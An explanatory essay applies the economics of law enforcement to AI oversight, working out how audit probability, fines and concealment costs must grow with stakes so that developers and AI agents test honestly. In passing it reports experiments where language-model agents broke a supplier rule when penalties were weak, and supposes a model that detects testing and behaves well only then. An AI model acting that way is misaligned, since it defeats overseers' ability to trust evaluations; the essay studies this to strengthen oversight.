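# Scaling audits and penalties with the stakes in AI oversight

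## The choice between checking honestly and hiding a failure

Outsiders cannot watch much of the safety work in artificial intelligence (AI). A law may require a company to test a system before selling it. The company may instruct an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to read the safety record before it acts. Either the company or the agent can do the required work, or skip it and hide the omission. Overseers respond with audits, which check for skipped or falsified work, and with penalties for what the audits uncover. The economics of law enforcement studies how strong audits and penalties must be to make obeying a rule a better option than breaking it. For AI, they must remain strong enough as the possible harm grows.

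Suppose a developer has finished a new model and, before releasing it, must test whether it can help users break into computer networks, as a regulator requires. The developer can run the test and fix any problems it finds, or it can skip the test, fabricate the results and release the model immediately.

Five quantities describe this choice. The stakes, *s*, are the harm if the release goes wrong, say $1 million. The verification cost, *V*, is the total cost to the developer of testing honestly, including specialists, computing time, repairs and the sales it loses while it waits, say $700,000. The concealment cost, *K*, is what it costs the developer to hide a skipped test. Inventing plausible results and keeping colleagues who know better quiet might cost $50,000. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that the regulator both discovers the violation and proves it. The sanction, *F*,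 is the loss the regulator then imposes.

### The expected sanction

Economists weigh a loss that may never come in the way that Becker (1968) set out in *Crime and Punishment*. A person, on Becker's account, commits an offence when its expected utility (the satisfaction from each outcome, weighted by how likely the outcome is) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the gain from the offence and F the punishment in money terms, that expected utility is

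pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y).

The first term covers being convicted, and the second covers escaping conviction. For a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payout, the expression reduces to Y − pF, where pF is the expected sanction.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the economic analysis of enforcement to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. They credit Becker with the first study of the probability of detection as something society chooses and pays for. The developer's figures come from their example, in which a precaution costs $700, the chance of detection is 25% and the fine is $4,000. The expected fine is $1,000, so taking the precaution is cheaper. The developer's case multiplies the dollar amounts by a thousand and adds the cost of concealment.

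Becker's formula has no separate term for concealment, and money an offender spends on hiding would lower Y. A separate term is useful because the developer pays K whether or not it is caught, but pays F only if caught. The developer compares V with the deterrence, D = pF + K, which is the full expected cost of violating the rule and hiding it.

| Detection probability | Sanction | Expected sanction | Deterrence (with K = $50,000) | Cheaper choice when the test costs $700,000 |
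|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4 million | $1 million | $1.05 million | Run the test |
| 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $1.05 million | Run the test |
| 25% | $2 million | $500,000 | $550,000 | Skip it and hide |

At a 25% chance of detection, any fine above $2.6 million is enough in this example. A much larger fine does no harm if the regulator makes no mistakes, because a developer can always avoid it by running the test. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about fault-based rules in general, where only those who fall below a standard pay.

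A 25% chance of a $4 million fine deters as much as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine only if the person facing it is risk neutral. Becker showed that a person who dislikes risk responds more to a larger punishment, while a person who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which Becker took as a sign that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

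The $1 million of harm is not part of the comparison because it falls on other people. It affects the developer's choice only if it changes V, K, p or F, and it may change them at different rates or leave some unchanged.

### A regulator over a developer, a developer over an agent

Becker's terms apply easily when a regulator oversees a developer. The developer is a firm that wants money, and F can be a fine, a ban from the market, damages or the loss of collateral. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives examples of fines and bans from the policing of cartels. The European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, and the World Bank barred the company Colas Madagascar for two years for collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project. Becker's treatment of prison suggests how to put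 a monetary value on a ban. He valued a sentence at the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value of the lost freedom. By the same method, a ban costs a firm the profit it would have made, so the same ban can be a much heavier penalty for one developer than for another.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Outsiders who see only published material usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Less careful developers can therefore make similar claims to careful ones while spending less on safety work. This argument about incentives does not establish how often companies give in to them, but it suggests that the usual violation would be running too narrow a test or leaving a finding out of the report,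 rather than inventing results.

When the developer puts an AI agent to work, it becomes the overseer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses a benchmark to give a model almost the same choice as the developer in the example. The model can inspect safety evidence before it deploys a system, or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. Inspection costs between 0 and 60 points in the ordinary conditions. If inspection always revealed a coming failure, a model maximizing its expected points would inspect whenever the chance of failure exceeded the inspection cost divided by 150. That threshold is about 7% when inspection costs 10 points and 40% when it costs 60. But the 150 points represent the damage from the failure itself. The game has no auditor, so it has no p or F in the sense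 used above. A developer that wants more checking than these payoffs produce has to add its own sanction.

During training, the natural sanction is a lower reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to check the answers. In their basic model the solver's incentive to behave well is

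p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω,

where p_audit is the chance of an audit, r_A is the reward for a good answer, r_M is the reward after an audit exposes a bad one, and Ω is what the solver gains from misbehaving. The gap between the two rewards plays the part of F, and the first term is therefore an expected sanction. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the same device in an experiment, with random audits and fines during training that keep pF fixed at 1.

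After training, a developer or a platform can take permissions away. Idowu and colleagues list closing an agent's communication channels, revoking its access to tools, moving it to a pool of low-value work, and excluding it temporarily or permanently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a graded version in which every party that deals with an agent reduces its standing in proportion to a verified breach and restores it once the breach is remedied.

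These measures resemble fines and bans but work somewhat differently. A fine makes an offence more expensive without changing what the offender wants, whereas a training penalty changes the model itself. When Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized", they mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, without claiming that the model reasons about rewards. Removing permissions may not deter an agent but can still be useful, because an agent without network access cannot misuse the network. Becker noted that prison has the same side effect, preventing offences for as long as the sentence lasts.

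*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, discusses further limits of the comparison between AI agents and people. Penalties influence people because people want money and freedom, but AI agents don't want these things by default. A developer could try to train an agent to want them, but an agent with its own interests would bring back the conflict of interest that the penalties were meant to fix. Kolt also observes that agents often fail because they lack competence. No penalty can make an agent carry out a test that is beyond its ability.

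It is also unclear who would bear the sanction. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent, retrain it slightly or restart it at almost no cost, so if a platform bars one version, a near-identical one can take its place with a clean record. Companies can also try to escape a penalty by changing their name or structure, but this takes them longer. Idowu and colleagues add that when several agents produce a harmful result together, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused it.

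Some agents nevertheless respond to stated penalties much as Becker would predict. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost $2,400 more and meant slower delivery. When the instructions described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a firmly worded rule in 34% of trials. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed in every trial. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the margin of error, roughly ten percentage points either way, is far too small to explain the difference.

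Yet the same model also obeyed every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. An agent that considered only expected costs would have broken the rule, since doing so carried no fine. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule in every trial, including those with the weak penalty. So the expected sanction explains the behavior of some agents under some instructions, and a developer would have to test its own agent to learn whether it is one of them. The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so an agent that weighed the fine was calculating on its employer's behalf.

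Okamoto and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to p and F than to K. In 96% of the violations the researchers classified, the models mentioned the rule they were breaking, so there was little concealment to observe.

### Verification cost and audit cost

The word "verification" is confusing here because writers use it for work done by both the developer and the overseer. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and in the audits they propose, an outside auditor does the confirming. The verification cost V, by contrast, is what the developer spends to do the safety work honestly. The audit cost is what the overseer spends to find out whether the developer did so.

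V affects the developer's decision directly, while audit cost affects it only through p, by limiting how many inspections the overseer can run and how thorough they are. Becker likewise used a separate function for the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with the probability of conviction. Agarwal and colleagues also charge the cost of an audit to the auditor model and leave it out of the solver's incentive.

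Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as the required confidence in the result rises. They propose four assurance levels, with auditors relying more on information from the company at the lower levels and able to rule out significant deception at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. This matters to an overseer worried about invented test results, because a cheap audit that trusts the company's documents may raise p very little.

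A developer sometimes pays its own auditor. If it owes the fee whether it ran the test or faked it, the fee cancels out of the comparison and is not part of V. The fee may still matter, because an auditor who depends on the developer's money has a reason to look less hard.

Audit cost also explains the appeal of rare inspections with heavy fines. The regulator in the example gets the same deterrence from a $10 million fine with a 10% chance of detection as from a $4 million fine with a 25% chance, and the larger fine lets it spend less on detection. It can save money this way only while it can still raise the fine, F.

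Now suppose the developer's next model could cause $10 million of harm instead of $1 million. If the regulator audits as often as before and charges the same fine, and faking the test results is no harder, skipping the test still has an expected cost of $1.05 million. Honest testing is cheaper only if it costs less than that. If the more dangerous model needs a longer test that costs more, the regulator has to raise p, F or both to keep honest testing the cheaper choice.

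## The condition that deterrence must meet as stakes rise

Every quantity in the developer's comparison may depend on the stakes, so write V(s), p(s), F(s) and K(s) for their values when a model could cause harm s. Honest testing costs no more than skipping the test and hiding it when

p(s)F(s) + K(s) ≥ V(s).

The left side is the deterrence, D(s). If the two sides are equal, assume that the developer runs the test.

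Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive nearly the same inequality for people who face an automated decision, such as loan applicants. An applicant can reach the lender's threshold honestly or by faking information. Faking is no better than honesty when the probability of detection, multiplied by the applicant's loss if caught, is at least the cost of qualifying honestly minus the cost of faking. The developer's inequality takes the same form when rearranged as pF ≥ V − K. In their example, acceptance is worth 1, earning a credential costs 0.6, misreporting assets costs 0.2, and an applicant caught misreporting loses 2. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant misreports. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

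Both the applicant and the developer can also give up. If testing costs more than the release is worth, an honest developer would cancel the release, so D has to match only the release's value. The examples below assume that the release is worth more than the test costs.

### How fast deterrence has to grow

Suppose the inequality holds for today's model. It will hold for every more dangerous model if D rises at least as fast as V from there on, because the surplus of D over V then never shrinks. Writing the rise in each quantity per additional unit of stakes with a prime, the product rule of calculus turns this requirement into

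p′F + pF′ + K′ ≥ V′.

The left side is the deterrence slope, and the right side is the verification slope. The first term on the left is the effect of better detection at the existing sanction, the second is the effect of a larger sanction at the existing chance of detection, and the third is any rise in the cost of concealment.

A $50 million fine with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected fine of $5 million. Raising the chance of detection to 12% adds $1 million, and so does raising the fine to $60 million. Doing both adds $2.2 million. The extra $200,000 arises because the higher chance of detection also applies to the added $10 million of fine. For small changes this extra amount is negligible, so the formula omits it.

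Because deterrence is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, increasing detection adds most when the fine is already large. If the chance of detection is only 1%, raising the fine by $10 million adds just $100,000 of deterrence.

If the overseer keeps p and F fixed, the left side depends only on K′. If faking the results is also no harder for a more dangerous model, the left side is zero, and every rise in V reduces the surplus.

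The surplus matters because the slope condition is sufficient but not necessary. If D starts above V but rises more slowly, the developer keeps testing until the surplus runs out. If D starts below V but rises faster, the developer tests only once the stakes are high enough for D to catch up. When both are straight lines, D = D₀ + ds and V = V₀ + vs, they meet at the crossing point

s = (D₀ − V₀) / (v − d).

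A flat deterrence slope is acceptable if the regulator is confident that no model will exceed the crossing point. But when deterrence is too weak at the lowest stakes, a steep slope is not enough, because the regulator also has to know whether the models it oversees lie above the crossing point.

### A worked example

Suppose a test costs $1 million plus five cents for each dollar of possible harm, or V = 1 + 0.05s in millions of dollars, and concealment costs nothing. The table shows the deterrence under four penalty policies. The developer runs the test whenever the deterrence is at least the test's cost, which is in the second column.

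| Stakes ($ million) | Cost of the test | Fixed fine of 50, p = 10% | Fine of 0.4s, p = 10% | Fine of 0.4s, p = 20% | Fine of 0.4s but at least 13.3, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The fixed fine of $50 million works only for stakes up to $80 million. A fine of 40% of the possible harm fails at every level of stakes, even though it raises the fine to $80 million for a model with stakes of $200 million. With a 10% chance of detection, each extra dollar of possible harm adds four cents to the expected fine but five cents to the cost of testing, and the expected fine is already $1 million below that cost when the stakes are zero.

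Doubling the chance of detection raises the deterrence slope to eight cents per dollar at stake, so the developer tests once the stakes reach about $33 million. Below that level, the proportional fine is too small to outweigh the fixed cost of the test, but a minimum fine of about $13.3 million would give the developer enough reason to test.

The smallest fine that deters at every level of stakes is V/p, which is 10 + 0.5s at a 10% chance of detection and 5 + 0.25s at 20%. A regulator could instead keep the fine at $50 million and raise the chance of detection, which would have to be 22% at stakes of $200 million and 100% at $980 million. Above $980 million, even perfect detection would not deter without a larger fine, which the law may forbid or the developer may be unable to pay.

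The inequality determines whether a developer obeys a rule, but not whether the rule is worth its cost. Whether the regulator should want a minimum fine therefore depends on how much harm the test prevents. If the test removes a 10% chance of the harm, then for stakes below $20 million it costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The textbook fine in the economics of enforcement, which is the expected harm divided by the chance of detection, does not induce testing in these cases. At a 10% chance of detection, that fine equals s, and the developer tests only when the stakes are at least $20 million. A minimum fine of $13.3 million at a 20% chance of detection would push developers into testing at lower stakes too, at a net loss to society.

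*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates the point in time, rather than the level of stakes, at which deterrence requires more monitoring than the parties will pay for. In the model, two countries agree to pause the development of frontier AI, and each pays for monitoring that might reveal a secret advance by the other. A country that discovers an advance must restart its own program before the rival overtakes it. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, and monitoring that produces about 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter it. Each country would pay for up to 0.056 findings a month. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret program could catch up in 5.74 months, and deterrence would require about 0.067 findings a month. The required rate exceeds what the countries will pay for at month 18.9.

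Gan's agreement starts with a surplus, which runs out because a given amount of monitoring becomes less likely to catch a violator in time. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the surplus run out at month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and strategic control, so these dates are not forecasts.

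### Percentage growth and the integrity ratio

Regulators often think in proportions, such as a fine that doubles when the harm doubles. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If concealment is free, D is simply p times F, and small percentage changes in p and F add up. Deterrence therefore grows at least as fast as the cost of testing, in percentage terms, when

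elasticity of p + elasticity of F ≥ elasticity of V.

If the cost of testing doubles whenever the stakes double, a regulator that keeps the chance of detection (p) constant must double the fine (F). Alternatively, it could raise both by about 41%. If concealment has a positive but constant cost (K), p and F have to grow faster because K does not grow with the stakes. When K makes up a fifth of total deterrence (D), pF has to rise by 1.25% to raise D by 1%.

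This percentage condition is stricter than the slope condition whenever there is a surplus. Suppose D is $10 million, V is $5 million, and V rises by 10%, or $500,000. To keep the surplus at $5 million, D must rise by $500,000, or 5%. To meet the percentage condition, which keeps D at twice V, D must rise by $1 million, or 10%. The percentage condition suits an overseer that wants a safety margin proportional to the stakes, but it is stricter than necessary to deter the developer.

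When there is a deficit, the percentage condition is too weak to ensure compliance. In the worked example, the fine of 0.4s has an elasticity of one, while the elasticity of V is below one at every level of stakes because part of the cost is fixed. The policy with a 10% chance of detection therefore meets the percentage condition at every level but never produces compliance, because the ratio of D to V rises toward 0.8 without reaching it.

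*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies paid advice, where a similar ratio decides the outcome. A client pays an adviser, possibly an AI agent, according to an evaluator's verdict on the advice. The adviser can report faithfully or tailor its report to the evaluator. "Stakes" here means the size of the payment, and larger payments increase the rewards for both faithful advice and manipulation.

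Let m be the smallest advantage of faithful advice when the adviser cannot influence the evaluator. Let ε be the largest gap in probability between the real evaluator's verdicts and those of an evaluator beyond the adviser's influence, and let L measure how strongly the payment responds to the verdict. Della Penna proves that the flaws in the real evaluator can reduce the advantage of faithful advice by at most 2Lε. Half of that comes from the adviser's influence on the verdict and half from playing to biases that the evaluator already has. If the adviser also has an outside interest worth B in the client's decision, multiplying the payment by c guarantees faithful advice when

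c(m − 2Lε) > B.

Della Penna calls m/(2Lε) the integrity ratio. With m = 0.3, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5, and multiplying the payment by more than five outweighs an outside interest of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.75, and no payment restores the guarantee. In the worst case Della Penna constructs, a higher payment makes manipulation more profitable.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer. The ratio of its deterrence slope to its verification slope is 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, when the chance of detection is 20%, and 0.8 when it is 10%. The fixed $1 million testing cost takes the place of the outside interest, and dividing it by 0.08 − 0.05 gives the crossing point of about $33 million. Without fixed amounts, s would cancel from both sides, and the developer would comply at every level of stakes or at none. Della Penna adds that an outside interest can grow with the payment,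 as when a vendor's contract grows with the client's budget, and that raising the payment then achieves nothing.

Random audits raise the ratio. If the client uses the protected evaluator in a randomly chosen share of cases, ε falls by that share. In the example where the ratio is 0.75, auditing more than 25% of cases brings the ratio above one.

### When the violator loses what it gained

The condition so far lets the developer keep what it saved by skipping the test, even if the regulator catches it. A regulator can sometimes take the gain back, for example by ordering the test and confiscating the profit from the early release. The developer then keeps the saving only if it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

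pF + K ≥ (1 − p)V.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) proposes a supply-chain system in which each firm puts down a deposit that it can lose if it signs records that contradict each other. If a violation gains the firm g and is detected with probability p, the deposit must exceed g(1 − p)/p when detection reverses the gain and g/p when the firm keeps the gain. At a 50% chance of detection, letting the firm keep the gain doubles the necessary deposit. At 10%, the deposit must be ten times the gain instead of nine, so recovering gains helps little when most violators escape.

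Cochinescu recommends planning for the case where the firm keeps the gain, because by the time anyone proves supply-chain fraud, the counterfeit part is often in place and the payment has cleared. An early release of an AI model could be similar. A court might confiscate the revenue, but the developer may keep the customers it won by being first.

Where the regulator can recover the gain, the sanction gains a component equal to V, which grows with the stakes without any change in the law. The slope condition becomes

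p′(F + V) + pF′ + K′ ≥ (1 − p)V′.

In the worked example, the fixed fine would then work up to about $91 million instead of $80 million. The proportional fine with a 20% chance of detection would start to work at $20 million instead of $33 million.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, also assume that detection removes the gain. In their model, a trader seeking a risk manager's approval attaches an explanation, which the manager may audit. If G is the gain from a trade that breaks the rules and L the penalty on detection, their payoffs imply that the trader gains nothing by misreporting when p(G + L) is at least G plus the cost of an honest explanation minus the cost of a misleading one. The inequality printed in the paper swaps these two costs by mistake. This matters because an honest explanation that takes more work than a misleading one makes cheating more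 attractive, just as a high V and a low K do for the developer.

Deposits that grow with the stakes also impose a cost on honest participants. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has an agent lock up about $376,000 to take on a $100,000 task. At an annual yield of 5%, locking up that money for a day costs about $52. Honest and cheating agents both pay this, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it can discourage agents from taking the task at all. If auditors needed a year to find violations, locking up the same deposit would cost about $18,800, nearly a fifth of the task's value.

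### When the developer chooses which rule to break

A developer with several models can choose which tests to skip. Under the fixed fine in the worked example, skipping the test on a model with stakes of $20 million saves $2 million at an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer would run the test. Skipping it on a more dangerous model, with stakes of $200 million, saves $11 million at the same expected cost, so the developer would skip it.

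Economists use the term marginal deterrence for penalties that steer people who will offend anyway toward less harmful offences. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, published in 1992, finds that sanctions may have to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among offences than when they face only one. This result assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch every offence. If they can target particular offences, the best sanctions are the same for all offences. A regulator that knows which models are most dangerous, and can audit them more often, therefore has less need for fines that rise steeply with harm.

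Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, also assume a single rate of monitoring but let prosecution and punishment vary. They conclude that some very minor acts should be legal and that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm. Whether it should also do so for more harmful acts depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

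Their benchmark is the harm to society, but the developer's choice depends on the cost of testing. If that cost rises by five cents for each additional dollar of harm, an equal rise in the expected penalty is enough to keep an already compliant developer compliant, even though the harm rises far more.

Some evidence suggests that the steepness of penalties affects which offences people commit. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined data on the sentences of US inmates with measures of maximum punishments and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. They found that steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes. This is a correlation based on people in prison, so it is at best indirect evidence about companies deciding whether to test a product.

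### Assumptions behind the condition

The formula assumes that the developer is risk neutral. A common way to model dislike of risk is to assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, a developer with $100 million would find a 10% chance of a $50 million fine as bad as a certain loss of about $6.7 million, although the expected fine is $5 million. In the worked example, this developer would keep testing up to stakes of about $114 million instead of $80 million. If Becker was right that offenders tend to like risk, the fixed fine would start to fail at stakes below $80 million.

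The formula also treats the choice as a one-off decision. Cochinescu argues that repeated dealings strengthen deterrence, while a reputation worth more than one transaction can weaken it. The balance is uncertain for AI developers. A developer caught skipping tests could lose future business, which belongs in F, but a lead gained by skipping them could benefit the developer for years, which makes skipping more attractive.

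*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) studies repeated choices when the overseer can take deposits and reduce reputations. For each situation and each way of cheating, it divides the temptation to cheat by a "detection gap", which measures how well the observed outcomes reveal the cheating. The case with the largest ratio is the hardest to deter. In the developer's example, the corresponding ratio is V/p, the smallest fine that works. If the chance of detection stays at 10%, this ratio is highest for the most dangerous model. A regulator that must set one fine for all models with stakes up to $200 million would have to set it at $110 million, even though $20 million would be enough for a model with stakes of $20 million.

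The developer must also know p. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the overseer announces its audit policy in advance and sticks to it. Without an announcement, the developer acts on its own estimate of p. If a regulator doubles its audits of dangerous models and developers do not find out, their choices are the same as if p′ were zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions as an extension of the basic theory.

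Finally, the condition assumes that the regulator never punishes a developer that ran the test. If honest developers face a probability q of a mistaken fine, honesty costs V + qF, and the condition becomes

(p − q)F + K ≥ V.

With p at 10% and q at 2%, the $50 million fine provides only $4 million of useful deterrence and stops working when the stakes reach $60 million. A larger fine would restore the incentive but would also cost the wrongly accused more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for such errors and find that more auditing improves welfare only up to the level that just deters faking.

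## Why honest verification costs more at higher stakes

The worked example assumed that each additional dollar of possible harm adds five cents to the cost of a test. Tests cost more at higher stakes partly because failures have to be rarer when they would do more harm, and it takes many trials to show that something is rare.

Suppose a developer runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. This takes about 3/r trials. For a rate of 1%, the exact number is 299, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure for keeping the risk of a false certification below 5%.

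Let L be the expected harm that a regulator will tolerate each time the system could fail. A failure costs s, so the highest tolerable failure rate is L/s, and the developer needs 3s/L trials. The table uses L = $10,000 and a price of $167 per trial.

| Stakes | Tolerable failure rate | Trials without a failure | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 300 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 3,000 | $500,000 |
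| $100 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | $5 million |

At that price, the trials cost five cents per dollar at stake, as in the worked example. More generally, if one trial costs c, the trials add 3c/L to the verification slope. Under these assumptions, AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests used to test language models, is large enough for stakes of about $1.7 million.

The slope assumes the regulator holds L fixed. If it tolerates more expected harm from more dangerous systems because they also bring larger benefits, the number of trials rises more slowly. If L grows in proportion to s, the number doesn't rise at all. If the regulator is especially averse to catastrophes and lowers L as the stakes rise, the number of trials grows faster than the stakes.

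A developer also needs a system that is likely to pass. If its true failure rate is half the limit, the chance of getting through 3/r trials without a failure is only 22%. To pass nine times out of ten, the true rate must be about one twenty-eighth of the limit. The developer can pay for repairs until the system is that good, or for a longer test that allows a few failures, and either expense adds to V.

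Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to RAND Corporation calculations reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance is again 3/r. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

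Their calculation leaves out what engineers know before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build such a vehicle without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose a system either never fails or fails at rate r. Starting from even odds, about 3/r clean trials reduce the probability of the bad case to 5%. If earlier evidence makes the good case four times as likely as the bad one, about 1.6/r trials are enough. Good engineering evidence can therefore reduce the number of trials needed by almost half, if the regulator has reason to believe it.

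### When more trials do not help

The 3/r rule requires independent trials that resemble real use. Thirty attempts at each of ten tasks make 300 trials, but if all the attempts at a given task succeed or fail together, the 300 trials contain only as much information as ten. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

Published results often make it hard to tell how many independent trials a developer ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google counted a challenge as solved if its Gemini model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. These examples were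 not selected to show how common such reporting is.

Real use may also give a system more chances than the test did. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources. A test measures single attempts from starting points the tester prepared, but an agent in the world may try many times and keep its progress. For example, an agent might complete each of a task's four steps 10% of the time. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, only one run in 10,000 succeeds, and 300 full runs would probably produce no successes. If the agent can resume from its last completed step, it needs about 40 attempts on average.

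Repeating a test does not help if the test cannot trigger the fault. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model detects the test and behaves well only during it, and that such a model would fail 10% of the time in real use. This possibility adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected failure rate, however many trials the developer runs. At stakes of $1 million, that is $1,000 of expected harm, well within the tolerated $10,000. At $100 million, it is $100,000. The developer of the more dangerous system therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or its training.

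### Deeper access, scarce experts and lost time

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that give an idea of what such evidence would involve. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the developer must provide | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
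| 2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages | Sabotage of the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware for inspection, unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

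The fee is part of V if a developer can avoid it by skipping the assessment. The developer's staff also have to assemble records, give interviews and build the logging systems. Brundage and colleagues expect the higher levels to take more staff time.

If a regulator assigned these levels by stakes, V would rise in steps. A developer just below the threshold for level 2 might pay $500,000, and one just above it at least $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine for developers above the threshold would have to be $5 million higher to offset that step, unless deterrence was already stronger than necessary.

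Expertise may also cost more where the stakes are higher. A thorough audit can require specialists in biological weapons, computer security and AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Brundage and colleagues consider the shortage of such people a bottleneck. They add that audit firms, which are usually much smaller than AI developers, may decline to audit the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

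A developer also loses revenue while a release waits. If a model would earn $20,000 a day, a 30-day test costs the developer $600,000. A model with ten times as many users might earn ten times as much and put ten times as much at risk. If its test takes 60 days, the delay costs $12 million, which is 20 times as much. More trials don't necessarily take more days, because a developer can run many at once, but repairing a fault and testing again is harder to speed up.

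### The cost of human checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of verifying work to fall much more slowly than the cost of automating it. In their model, more computing power and more recorded knowledge make automation cheaper. The cost for a person to verify a task is

w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake would come to light, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer, reveals some errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experience shortens the effective wait, but experienced people charge more. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per task.

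Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. They predict that the gap will widen as computing gets cheaper and as AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. They base this prediction on assumptions about how the costs of automation and verification will change, and do not measure either cost.

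A more dangerous task costs more to verify only if its mistakes take longer to surface or it needs scarcer experts, because the formula does not include the stakes themselves. People may also be willing to spend more on verification as the stakes rise, which would narrow the gap.

The cost of checking individual outputs may also rise more slowly than in the trials calculation. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) suggest that a person who spends effort x checking an AI's output detects an error with probability 1 − e^(−αx), where α measures the checker's skill. Under this formula, reducing the share of missed errors from 1% to 0.01% takes twice the effort, whereas demonstrating a failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many trials. Each unit of effort becomes more expensive as the checker moves from spotting obvious mistakes to redoing calculations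 or consulting specialists, but with α = 10 and one of their suggested cost curves, the total cost still rises only about 2.4-fold. The formula assumes that each extra unit of effort finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the cost rises faster if the last errors are the hardest to see.

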